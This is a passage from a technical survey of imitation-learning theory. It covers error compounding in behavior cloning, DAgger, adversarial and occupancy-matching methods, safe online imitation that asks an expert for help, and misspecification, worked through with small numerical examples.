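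Interactive imitation doesn't improve the worst case either. Suppose the learner plays 999 episodes itself and the expert names the right action in every state the learner reaches. If the learner ignores this advice, it falls into the trap and learns nothing more in that episode. Its best plan is to follow the expert throughout, which produces the same data as 999 demonstrations. This limit exists because the learner can ask only about states it reaches. If it could ask about any state at any step, it could copy the expert exactly after 1,100 questions (11 states at 100 steps).

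The bound describes the worst world for each number of demonstrations, not the learning curve in a single world. The rare states have probability 1/1000 because that value maximizes the loss for 999 demonstrations. With ten times as many demonstrations, the loss falls from 8.75 to about 0.001 in the same world, but only to about 0.9 if the rare states also become ten times rarer.

### One table per step, or one for all

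The 999 demonstrations contain 99,900 visits. A single table for all steps can use every one of them, and the chance that a given rare state is missing from all of them is about 10⁻⁴³. The loss almost vanishes, provided that the expert makes the same choice in a state at every step. If it doesn't, the shared table averages over its choices:

| Average loss out of 100 | Expert's choice in each state is the same at every step | Expert's choice varies at random from step to step |
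|---|---|---|
| Separate table for each step | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| One shared table | almost 0 | about 99 |

In the last case, the shared table gives each action a probability of about 1/2 even in the common state, so the clone usually falls into the trap within a step or two.

A more general bound from Foster and colleagues shows where the extra factor H comes from. For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most of order H · log|Π| / N, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers. With two actions, there are 2^S deterministic tables if all steps share the same rows, and 2^(SH) if each step has its own. Their logarithms are proportional to S and SH, so the bounds are of order SH/N and SH²/N. The H that remains in both bounds comes from the total reward possible in an episode. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the horizon only if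 rewards accumulate over the episode or the expert's policy may change with the step.

A shared table helps less when an episode keeps visiting the same states. Suppose each episode stays in its starting state for all 100 steps, whatever the learner does, and only the expert's action earns a reward. Each demonstration therefore contains one state, repeated 100 times. With the same ten rare states and 999 demonstrations, the clone starts in an unseen state with probability 0.37% and then loses half the reward. Its average loss is about 0.18, which is of order SH/N.

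### Why random experts cost little more

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the expected gap for a random expert is at most of order SH² · log N / N, only a logarithmic factor more than for a deterministic expert. This holds even though the error in the estimated action probabilities shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

Errors in the clone's probabilities tend to cancel. Suppose an expert opens the left door half the time, and only opening the left door earns a reward, which is 1. After 100 demonstrations, the clone's probability of opening the left door is typically off by about 0.05, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. Averaged over all possible data sets, the clone therefore earns the same reward as the expert.

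A coupling argument extends this to long episodes. A coupling builds two random processes from the same random draws so that their outcomes can be compared directly. The argument here treats the expert as if it had drawn its actions in advance and kept a list of them for each row. Whenever a demonstration reaches a row, the expert takes the next action on that row's list. This does not change the distribution of the demonstrations.

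A policy that always repeats the first recorded action in each row and guesses in the empty rows earns the same reward as the clone, on average over data sets. This is because the first recorded action is in effect a random choice from all the recorded ones, and an episode uses each row at most once, since every step has its own rows.

A second, imaginary policy also has access to the lists for the empty rows. It always takes the first action on the list, which is a draw from the expert's policy, so on average it earns the same reward as the expert.

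These two policies differ only in empty rows, so the expected gap is at most H times the probability that the second policy reaches an empty row during an episode. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this probability is at most SH · ln N / N. The logarithm appears because the second policy's actions come from the same lists as the demonstrations, so the two are not independent and the simpler missing-mass calculation doesn't apply.

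The result holds on average over data sets. With any one data set, the clone in the door example typically earns about 0.05 more or less than the expert, and this difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The result is therefore compatible with Foster and colleagues' proof that a gap of order 1/√N is unavoidable for random experts. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that this proof allows the expert to be suboptimal. An optimal expert randomizes only between equally good actions, so the clone loses nothing by getting their probabilities slightly wrong.

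### Knowing where actions lead

Cloning ignores the transitions, so knowing them doesn't help it fill the empty rows. But a learner with an accurate simulator can work out where each action leads from an unseen state and compare the result with the states the expert visited. In the 12-state world, one of the two actions leads to the trap, which appears in no demonstration. A learner that tries to match the expert's occupancy measure will therefore choose the other action. It has to guess only at the last step, because no later state follows.

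Xu and colleagues simulated a similar world with 19 good states, one trap and two actions, where each episode starts in a random good state. They compared cloning with adversarial imitation, in which the learner adjusts its policy to match the recorded occupancies while an opponent looks for the differences that remain. The adversarial method knew the transitions, and cloning had only the demonstrations. The expert earns 1 per step, and the losses are averages over 20 runs:

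| Demonstrations | Steps | Loss with cloning | Loss with adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.89 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 998.87 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 997.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,998.88 | 0.71 |

The adversarial method succeeded even though one demonstration gives a very poor estimate of the occupancy measure. The absolute errors totalled 189 over 100 steps, out of a possible 200. Xu and colleagues proved that in worlds with such traps, the loss from exact matching stays below a constant that does not depend on the horizon, because the learner makes mistakes only at the last step. Three other adversarial methods, including Ho and Ermon's, lost between 0.58 and 0.94 over 100 steps.

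Cloning does worse in this simulation than it needs to, because Xu and colleagues gave it a separate table for each step. With one demonstration, each table has only one of its 19 rows filled, so the clone makes a mistake on about 47% of its steps and earns about 1.1 before it falls into the trap. But the expert in this world takes the same action at every step. If that action leads to all the good states equally often, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps almost certainly visits all 19, and one table shared across steps would copy the expert exactly. The simulation therefore shows how much the transitions help a learner that can't assume the expert's policy stays the same from step to step.

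Xu and colleagues also trained neural networks to control a simulated hopping robot, with five runs per setting. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, the expert's reward was 3,202. Cloning earned 2,543 less than that, and the adversarial method earned 33 less. With one demonstration of 100 steps, cloning earned only 3 less than the expert, and the adversarial method earned 16 less.

Knowing the transitions doesn't help if they are the same for every action. Xu and colleagues tested this in a world with 100 equally likely starting states, where each episode stays in the state where it starts. Over 100 steps, the adversarial method lost 49.5 with one demonstration and 18.2 with 100 demonstrations. A clone that chooses actions by coin toss in unseen states would lose about the same, 49.5 and 18.3.

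### When matching goes wrong

Matching occupancies can also introduce errors in states that the demonstrations do cover. Another example from Xu and colleagues has two equally likely starting states and a single step. By chance, four of ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. A policy that always takes the expert's action has an occupancy of 0.5 in each state, so its total mismatch with the recorded 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2. A policy that takes the wrong action 20% of the time in the first state has occupancies of 0.4 and 0.5 for the expert's actions and 0.1 for the wrong one. Its mismatch is also 0.2, so matching occupancies may produce this policy, which loses 0.1 of the reward, while cloning would make no mistakes.

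Ho and Ermon similarly warn that in large environments, a finite sample misses most state-action pairs, even ones the expert sometimes visits. Matching the sample exactly would force the learner to avoid those pairs only because the data lacked them. Their method therefore requires only an approximate match.

Rajaraman and colleagues proposed MIMIC-MD for deterministic experts and known transitions, and it combines copying with matching. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves and copies the expert in every row that the first half fills. For the other rows, it takes the trajectories in the second half that pass through at least one of them, and records how often they reach each state-action pair at each step from their first unfilled row onward. It then chooses actions for the unfilled rows so that the policy reaches each pair at each step by way of those rows about as often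 as the recorded trajectories do.

The advantage is that the method has to estimate only a small part of the occupancy measure. By step t, the expert has passed through an unfilled row with probability of order St/N at most. Estimating how a total probability m is spread over S states from N samples gives an error of order √(Sm/N). With m = St/N, this error is S√t/N, and adding it up over H steps gives an expected gap of order

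S · H^(3/2) / N

Ignoring constants, MIMIC-MD guarantees a gap no larger than the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N. For 100 steps, the second bound is ten times smaller than cloning's SH²/N. Matching the whole occupancy measure guarantees only the first bound. With 12 states and 100 steps, that bound is weaker than cloning's once there are more than about 120,000 demonstrations.

The 2020 version of the method required solving a difficult optimization problem. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) rewrote the problem as one that a computer can solve efficiently. A learner may not need to know the transitions beforehand. Freihaut and colleagues cite a later method, MB-TAIL, that achieves the best possible rate for large data sets by trying out actions in the world.

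### The limit with known transitions

The 2021 paper also proved that every method has a gap of order H^(3/2)/N in some three-state world, even if it knows the transitions. The idea is easiest to see with four states. An episode usually starts in a waiting state and moves to a junction with probability 1/N at each step. At the junction, the expert enters either a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or one that gives no reward, and it stays in that state until the episode ends. Its choice at the junction may depend on the step.

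With 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, the junction appears about once at each step on average, and at nearly 40 of the 100 steps it doesn't appear at all. Where both doors lead is known, but the expert uses both of them, so the learner can't infer the expert's choice at those steps. If each choice is equally likely, the expert's expected total reward remains uncertain by about 0.17. If a learner could reliably match the expert under every reward function, its policy would reveal the expert's expected reward, so an error of this order is unavoidable. The uncertainty grows like H^(3/2) rather than H² because the effects of the unknown choices partly cancel.

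The learner can do better if it also knows that the expert is optimal for the true reward. In the four-state world, the gap then falls to order H/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner uses a shared table for all steps, even though the expert's choices may vary with the step. At the junction, it chooses each door with probability equal to the share of recorded visits in which the expert chose that door. This works because an episode passes the junction at most once, so the learner enters each room about as often as the expert does on average. If the transitions are unknown, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

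For deterministic experts that need not be optimal, the bounds are as follows, apart from constants:

| What the learner has | Best guarantee | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| The expert's advice in states it reaches | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Demonstrations and transitions (at least three states) | SH^(3/2)/N | the larger of H^(3/2)/N and SH/N |

The limit SH/N in the last row comes from worlds where each episode stays in its starting state. The guarantee in that row is larger than this limit by a factor equal to the smaller of S and √H, which is 10 for 12 states and 100 steps. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that a learner can match the expert's probability of being in any one chosen state at a given step with an average error of order 1/N, however long the episode. They left open whether one policy can do this for all states at once, which would reduce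 the gap between learner and expert to order SH/N.

This question still appears to be open. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the 2020 result as an established lower bound for the tabular setting. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reuses the 2020 starting distribution, with one common state and many rare ones, to prove a new lower bound for learning from demonstrations alone.

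## Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

A clone may choose the wrong action because of an empty row, because a neural network confuses two similar states, or because training stopped too early. Whatever the cause, the error rate ε, measured on held-out demonstrations, is the share of the expert's visits on which the clone would choose a different action. How much reward the clone loses depends on what happens after a mistake.

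Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each worth 1, and the clone errs with probability 0.001 at every step. If a mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If a mistake is final, the clone earns the reward for step t only if it has made no mistake up to then, which has probability 0.999ᵗ. The expected loss is then

(1 − 0.999) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 4.9

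| Steps (H) | Loss if each mistake costs one step | Loss if the first mistake is final | H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Lengthening the task from 100 to 200 steps doubles the loss if each mistake loses one step's reward, but nearly quadruples it if the clone never recovers from its first mistake. In the second case, the growth slows at 1,000 steps because the clone can't lose more than the total reward.

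### The first mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, for a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the imitation gap is at most H²ε, where H is the horizon. This bound is in the last column of the table. The proof is the previous section's argument with error rates in place of the missing mass. Let ε_t be the error rate on the expert's visits at step t, so that ε is the average of ε₁, …, ε_H.

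Until its first mistake, the clone is where the expert would have been, so the first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε_t. It can cost at most the reward of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the steps gives

imitation gap ≤ H · ε₁ + (H − 1) · ε₂ + … + 1 · ε_H ≤ H · (ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H²ε

The proof must assume the worst about everything after the first mistake, because ε measures the clone's error only in states that the expert visits. A clone with a tiny ε may choose wrongly in every other state. Supervised learning usually assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but a policy's actions change which states it will face.

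Mistakes can compound even when they can be corrected later. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov (2018) works through an example by Kääriäinen in which a program labels a sequence with 0s and 1s. The correct label never changes. At each step the program repeats its own previous label, except that with probability ε it slips and switches to the other one. After one slip, it stays wrong until another slip corrects it. With ε = 0.001 and a correct start, the next 100 labels contain 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only one label.

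### A world that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell's example has three states, which we can call the start, the road and the ditch. At the start, the expert takes action 1, which leads to the road. On the road, it takes action 2, which keeps it there. Taking action 2 at the start leads to the ditch. In the ditch, the expert would take action 1, but the clone takes action 2 and stays there. The loss is 1 for each step on which the clone acts differently from the expert.

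Suppose the clone takes the wrong action at the start with probability 0.1 and never errs on the road. The expert spends only one step in 100 at the start, so the clone's error rate averaged over the expert's steps is 0.1%. The clone has a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, so its expected loss is 10, exactly H²ε. This is about twice the 4.9 calculated above because all the errors fall on the first step, where an error loses the most steps.

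Rajaraman and colleagues observe that a table would never produce this clone. A single demonstration shows the right action at the start and on the road, so the table copies the expert perfectly and never enters the ditch. The example therefore shows how much harm a given error rate can do, but not how low an error rate the learner can reach from data. Their own world with rare states and a trap does show this, because gaps in the data there make errors unavoidable.

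### DAgger

The clone does badly in the ditch because no demonstration shows what to do there. Interactive imitation can fill this gap. Ross and Bagnell's early version trains a separate policy for each step, in order, on the states to which the policies for the earlier steps lead. This takes as many rounds of training as there are steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which trains one policy for all steps:

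1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recording.
2. The learner's policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the learner records the states it reaches.
3. The expert names the action it would have taken in each of these states.
4. The learner adds the states and answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

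In the early rounds, the expert can also take over at randomly chosen steps. This keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of predictors that are tested on new data in every round. In DAgger, each round tests the current policy on the states it visits. DAgger then fits the next policy to all the data collected so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. For suitable loss functions (Ross and colleagues assume strongly convex ones), the average loss of this strategy over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. So if some policy in the family agrees with the expert on all the collected states, at least one of DAgger's policies must make few mistakes in the states it visits.

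### Recoverability

A low error rate on the learner's own visits gives a better bound than H²ε if the expert can recover from mistakes. The recoverability constant u is the most reward that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

u = max [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)], over all states s, actions a and steps

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert for the rest of the episode.

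Ross and colleagues prove that the gap is then at most uHε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own visits. The bound follows from comparing policies that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert after that, running from the expert at t = 0 to the learner at t = H. Raising t by one replaces the expert with the learner on a single step, in a state that the learner reached by itself. This adds at most u to the gap if the learner errs there and nothing if it doesn't. All H changes together add at most u times the expected number of mistakes, or uHε.

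Being able to recover from a mistake reduces a learner's loss only if the learner knows how to recover. In the three-state example, suppose that action 1 leads from the ditch back to the road. The expert then loses one step after a wrong action, so u = 1. The clone still loses 10, because it never learned to take action 1 in the ditch. With DAgger, the expert gives the right action for the ditch after the learner first visits it. If the learner still errs at the start 10% of the time, it returns to the road after one wrong step and loses only 0.1. This equals uHε, since its error rate over its own visits is 0.1%.

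If a wrong action leads to a trap, u can be as large as H, and uHε is no better than H²ε. This is why asking the expert did not help in the previous section's trap world. That world is extreme because even the expert could not leave the trap, whereas a driver who drifts out of a lane can usually steer back.

### The early experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 images. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 5 rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that mixes policies at random, the kart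 still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone never learned what to do when standing right against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the learner encountered these situations during training and learned to get free. It travelled an average of about 2,980 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage, and about 3,030 when the expert also took over some steps in the early rounds.

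DAgger's gain over cloning was smaller in a test on handwritten words, where the learner used its guess for each letter to help read the next. Cloning identified 83.6% of the letters and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess does less damage there because the learner still receives a correct image of the next letter.

The linear controllers in these experiments probably couldn't represent their experts, which is a separate source of error. Many researchers still took the results as evidence that cloning inherently has an H² problem and that interaction fixes it. Interactive methods spread through robotics, and having an expert correct the learner's own output has returned in language models as on-policy distillation. In 2024, Foster and colleagues asked how much of the H² problem remains when the learner can represent the expert.

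### Counting whole trajectories

The usual argument against cloning has two steps. First, with N demonstrations and a family of |Π| policies, the error rate is at most of order log|Π|/N. Second, multiplying this rate by H² bounds the gap at order H² · log|Π|/N. Foster and colleagues note that neither step can be improved in general. The combined bound is still too pessimistic, because the environments that make one step tight do not make the other tight.

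In longer episodes, mistakes do more harm but are also easier to detect. For example, if a candidate policy errs on 0.1% of the expert's visits and its errors fall independently on different steps, it disagrees with the expert at least once in 9.5% of 100-step demonstrations. The chance that it fits 100 demonstrations perfectly is about 1 in 22,000. With 1,000-step episodes, it disagrees with the expert in 63% of demonstrations, so ten of them would rule it out just as reliably.

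Foster and colleagues measure error over whole episodes. Either the expert or the learned policy acts, and the trajectory distance ρ is the probability that the other would have chosen a different action at least once in the episode. ρ is the same whichever policy acts, because the episode is the same up to the first difference. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the imitation gap is at most R · ρ.

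The log loss controls this distance. As a maximum-likelihood method, cloning with log loss makes the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions small:

D² = Σ (√P_clone(trajectory) − √P_expert(trajectory))², summed over all trajectories

With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/N, if the family contains the expert's policy. For a deterministic expert, D² and ρ are equal up to a constant factor. Together, these facts give a gap of order R · log|Π|/N, in which the horizon appears only through R and |Π|:

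| | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R · log\|Π\| / N | H · R · log\|Π_h\| / N |
| Reward up to 1 per step (R = H) | H · log\|Π\| / N | H² · log\|Π_h\| / N |

Here |Π_h| is the number of rules available at one step. When the policy is a table, the bottom row gives the previous section's rates of SH/N and SH²/N.

The policy family also determines whether querying the expert helps. Foster and colleagues' version of DAgger has a gap of order u · H · log|Π_h|/N, up to further logarithmic factors. With separate parameters and R = H, this improves on cloning by a factor of H/u. With shared parameters, |Π_h| is about as large as |Π|, and the bound is no better than cloning's unless u is well below 1. No other interactive method can do better for every family. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states,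 two actions and two candidate policies in which every method has a gap of order H/N, even though u = 1 and the learner can query the expert.

Minimizing the number of wrong predictions gives the same guarantee as minimizing the log loss if the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic and the learner fits the data perfectly. Foster and colleagues add that the log loss is more robust to imperfect fitting. An excess of ε in the log loss lowers the expected reward by order Rε, while the same excess in the rate of wrong predictions can lower it by RHε. However, they sum the log loss over a whole trajectory but average the wrong predictions over its steps, so this comparison overstates the advantage. A clearer advantage is that the log loss also works for random experts.

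### Random experts

The trajectory distance is no use for an expert that randomizes, because even two runs of the same expert differ. Using the Hellinger distance directly, Foster and colleagues proved that the gap is at most of order

√(σ² · log|Π| / N) + R · log N · log|Π| / N

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. At each step, take the difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value of the expert's actions in that state. Then square the differences, add them up over the episode and take the expected value. For a deterministic expert σ² is 0, which leaves the fast 1/N rate.

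Two coin-tossing experts show how much σ² can vary. Both use a fair coin in 100-step episodes, and the learner has 100 demonstrations of each:

- One expert tosses the coin at the first step to choose between a room that pays 1 on every step and a room that pays nothing. Here σ² is 2,500. The clone's probability of choosing the paying room is typically off by 0.05, which changes its expected reward by 5.
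- The other expert tosses the coin at every step, and heads earns 1. Here σ² is 25. A shared table learns from 10,000 tosses, so its probability is typically off by only 0.005, which changes the expected reward by 0.5.

Both errors equal √(σ²/N). In the worst case, σ² is on the order of H², so a learner needs on the order of H² demonstrations for a fixed accuracy, even with shared parameters. If no single action can raise or lower the expected total by more than a constant, σ² is at most on the order of H, and on the order of H demonstrations are enough. Foster and colleagues proved that questioning the expert doesn't improve the worst case here either.

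Such errors cancel out when Rajaraman and colleagues average over data sets, but Foster and colleagues think this cancellation is specific to tabular policies and unlikely to hold for general policy families.

### What interaction can still offer

Asking the expert can help a great deal in some problems. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any mistake in the first. DAgger needs to learn only the correction, whereas cloning has to learn the complicated rule. The episodes have just two steps, so this benefit doesn't depend on a long horizon. In a related example, the expert also reports how much reward each action would lead to, and the learner can use these reports only if it receives them in states it reaches through its own actions.

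In another example, the expert never visits a particular state, but knowing what it would do there would reveal its whole policy. A learner that deliberately goes to that state and asks the expert what to do can then copy it perfectly. DAgger doesn't look for such states, so it does no better than cloning. These examples, which Foster and colleagues call somewhat contrived, do not show how often similar problems arise in practice.

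### Horizon in experiments

Foster and colleagues also tested their bounds with neural networks. They gave each learner the same architecture as its expert, so the learner could represent the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 for every episode length.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk. The share of the reward that the clone lost depended on the number of demonstrations but not on their length, which ranged from 50 to 500 steps. The total loss was therefore proportional to the episode length H, not to H². In the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes helped slightly, perhaps because each demonstration contained more data. In both tasks, the expert was deterministic and followed the same rule at every step. The walker's actions are continuous, which can make errors compound in a different way.

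In the language experiment, by contrast, clones trained on the same number of demonstrations did worse when the completions were longer. The clones were small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and they learned to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closes in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the decline to the task, since longer strings require a more complicated policy, which makes log|Π| larger. They show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length, which fits their explanation, but the measure is only a rough proxy for the amount of data a learner needs.

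The Walker2d and BeamRider results show that long episodes alone need not cause a loss that grows with H². They are consistent with the kart experiment, where the linear controller probably couldn't represent the human driver.

### Asking before acting

DAgger lets the learner make mistakes during training and corrects them afterwards, so it assumes that the learner can start again after every failed episode. If a mistake can't be undone and there are no restarts, the learner has to ask the expert before it acts.

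With a table and a deterministic expert, a simple rule is enough: when the learner reaches an empty row, the expert chooses the action and the learner records it. In the previous section's trap world, with 12 states and 100 steps, this learner never falls into the trap. It queries the expert at most 1,100 times, once for each row outside the trap. After 999 episodes it still makes about 0.37 queries per episode, whereas a clone of 999 demonstrations loses 8.75 in reward. This doesn't contradict the worst-case result, which requires the learner to act alone after training, because here the expert has to remain available.

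This rule fails for experts who choose their actions partly at random, because one recorded action doesn't show how often the expert would choose another. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner that can also handle such experts, as well as experts with memory and environments that never restart. One of its examples is a sales representative who emails clients and can't restart a damaged relationship.

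The learner starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the expert chose. It then takes seriously every candidate whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all likelier ones. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives:

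probability of taking action a unaided = smallest π(a | history) among the serious candidates

probability of asking the expert = 1 − the sum of these probabilities over all actions

Suppose two candidates for the plant colleague remain, one that waters moist soil with probability 1/2 and one that waters it with probability 3/4. The learner takes each action with the lower of the two candidates' probabilities, so it waters with probability 1/2, waits with probability 1/4 and asks with the remaining 1/4. If one candidate always watered and the other always waited, the lower probability would be 0 for both actions and the learner would certainly ask. It therefore asks most in situations where its data can't yet separate the candidates.

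### The guarantees and their assumptions

The guarantees need three assumptions:

- The expert's true policy is on the list. The list can be very broad, for example all policies that a computer program can calculate.
- α is well below the true policy's prior weight w. The true policy then always remains a serious candidate with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- For the guarantee about rare events, neither the world nor the expert responds to who chose an action. A client who treats the imitator differently would break this assumption.

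As long as the true policy remains a serious candidate, the learner is never more likely to take an action unaided than the expert would be to take it. This is because the learner uses the smallest probability that any serious candidate gives the action, which can't exceed the true policy's. In particular, it never takes an action that the expert would never take. If the learner asks the expert with probability θ, the total probability of each action, counting the times the expert chooses it, is at most (1 + θ) times the expert's.

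These small excesses can accumulate over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of any event under the imitator within a fixed period, such as the loss of a client, still approaches zero as its probability under the expert does, however bad the event is. However, the bound shrinks only like a power of the logarithm of the expert's probability, so it is informative only for events that are extraordinarily rare under the expert.

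The learner also asks questions less often over time, though it may never stop. The theorem bounds the expected sum of θ³ over all steps. A learner that asks with probability 1/√t at step t satisfies such a bound, yet asks about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, and the agent says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities give 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. A client quits once the evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities reaches 100 to 1. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. About three steps in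 eight included a request, so the learner asked a question on about 4% of requests.

The theorems are far too loose to predict this. If all candidates start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768. The bound on bad events falls below 1 only if their probability under the expert is less than about e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. The theorems show that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, and the toy example suggests that it can take far fewer questions than they guarantee. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the true policy must be among the candidates, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic, and that α is difficult to choose.

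Some such assumption is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) studies learners whose objective is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a single mistake can reduce the whole product to zero. In general, such a learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that if a learner can guarantee that it avoids catastrophe while asking on a vanishing share of steps, its average shortfall in reward also vanishes. The guarantee has to hold in every situation, since a policy that is safe in one world may still earn very little reward there.

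## A learner that cannot represent the expert

Cohen and colleagues' guarantees fail if the expert's policy isn't on the learner's list. This problem, called misspecification, arises whenever a learner chooses from a restricted family of policies that doesn't contain the expert's, and it remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

In a small example, an operator controls a water pump that is either running or off. At each step, the operator can press the power button or leave it alone. Pressing the button starts the pump if it is off and stops it if it is running. If the operator leaves a running pump alone, it cuts out with probability 1/9. Each step with the pump running earns a reward of 1. The expert presses the button only when the pump is off. In the long run, the pump is running on 90% of the expert's steps and off on the other 10%.

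A full table copies this expert exactly. Suppose instead that the learner's table has a single row for both states, although the recordings distinguish them. If p is the probability of leaving the pump alone, the average log loss per step is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The fitted copy therefore leaves the pump alone with probability 0.9 and presses the button with probability 0.1, whatever the pump is doing. On the expert's visits, it chooses the wrong action 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A copy that always left the pump alone would err on 10% of these visits, and no other setting of the row does better. The calculation already uses the expert's true frequencies, so more recordings would not change the result.

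### The copy's own visits

The 90% and 10% apply to a pump under the expert's control. When the fitted copy takes over, a running pump switches off with probability 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 0.2 at each step, and the copy restarts a stopped pump with probability only 0.1, so the pump is off two-thirds of the time and the copy errs on 63% of its steps.

| Copy | Errors on the expert's visits | Errors on its own visits | Time the pump runs |
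|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the pump alone | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Log-loss fit (p = 0.9) | 18% | 63% | 33% |
| Fit to the expert's answers on the copy's own visits (p ≈ 0.48) | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Always presses the button | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The copies that match the recordings most closely keep the pump running the least. The third row shows where an interactive method such as DAgger would settle. Such a method helps considerably, but it can't reach the expert's 90% because no single row can.

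### Three sources of error

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between expert and copy into three errors. Misspecification error comes from what the learner's policy family can't express, and better algorithms or more computation can't reduce it. Finite-sample error comes from limited demonstrations, and optimization error comes from an imperfect search within the family.

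All three can add to the pump's log loss. Misspecification adds 0.325 per step, the difference between the loss at p = 0.9 and the loss of 0 for the expert's own policy. With 100 independent recorded visits, the fitted p is typically off by 0.03, which adds about 0.005. Stopping the optimizer early, at p = 0.8, would add 0.037.

| Learner | Misspecification | Limited data | Imperfect optimization |
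|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, Markov expert | No | Yes | No |
| Table with shared rows | Yes, if the expert acts differently in states that share a row | Yes | No |
| Neural network | Possible | Yes | Possible |

Tables have no optimization error because counting minimizes the log loss exactly. But even a full table cannot represent an expert that relies on memory or on information missing from the record.

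A smaller log loss doesn't always mean better control. The copy with p = 0.8 keeps the pump running 41% of the time, compared with 33% for the copy that minimizes log loss.

### Which mistakes are costly

Missing information is one cause of misspecification in robotics. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also mention humanoid robots whose bodies can't reproduce a person's movements, and wear that makes a robot respond differently from the one the expert used for the demonstrations.

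When a learner must make some mistakes, its best policy depends on which ones do the most harm, and expert recordings may not show this. Suppose the pump had a reset button instead of a toggle, so that pressing it did nothing to a running pump. The recordings would be identical, because the expert never presses the button while the pump is running. But a copy that always pressed it would keep the pump running 90% of the time, as the expert does. Minimising the log loss would still give p = 0.9, which keeps the pump running 47% of the time. To tell the two pumps apart, the learner has to press the button itself or use a simulator. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue for the same reason that imitation under misspecification requires interaction with the environment.

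If the learner already knows the transitions, it can choose well from a finite family. Their STILE method compares the occupancy measure of each candidate with the recorded one. With discount factor γ, its expected loss is at most

3/(1 − γ) · (smallest distance between a candidate's occupancy measure and the expert's)

plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N. The distance here is the sum of absolute differences between occupancy measures that each add up to 1. The method needs few demonstrations for the size of the family, but comparing every pair of policies is impractical when the family is large.

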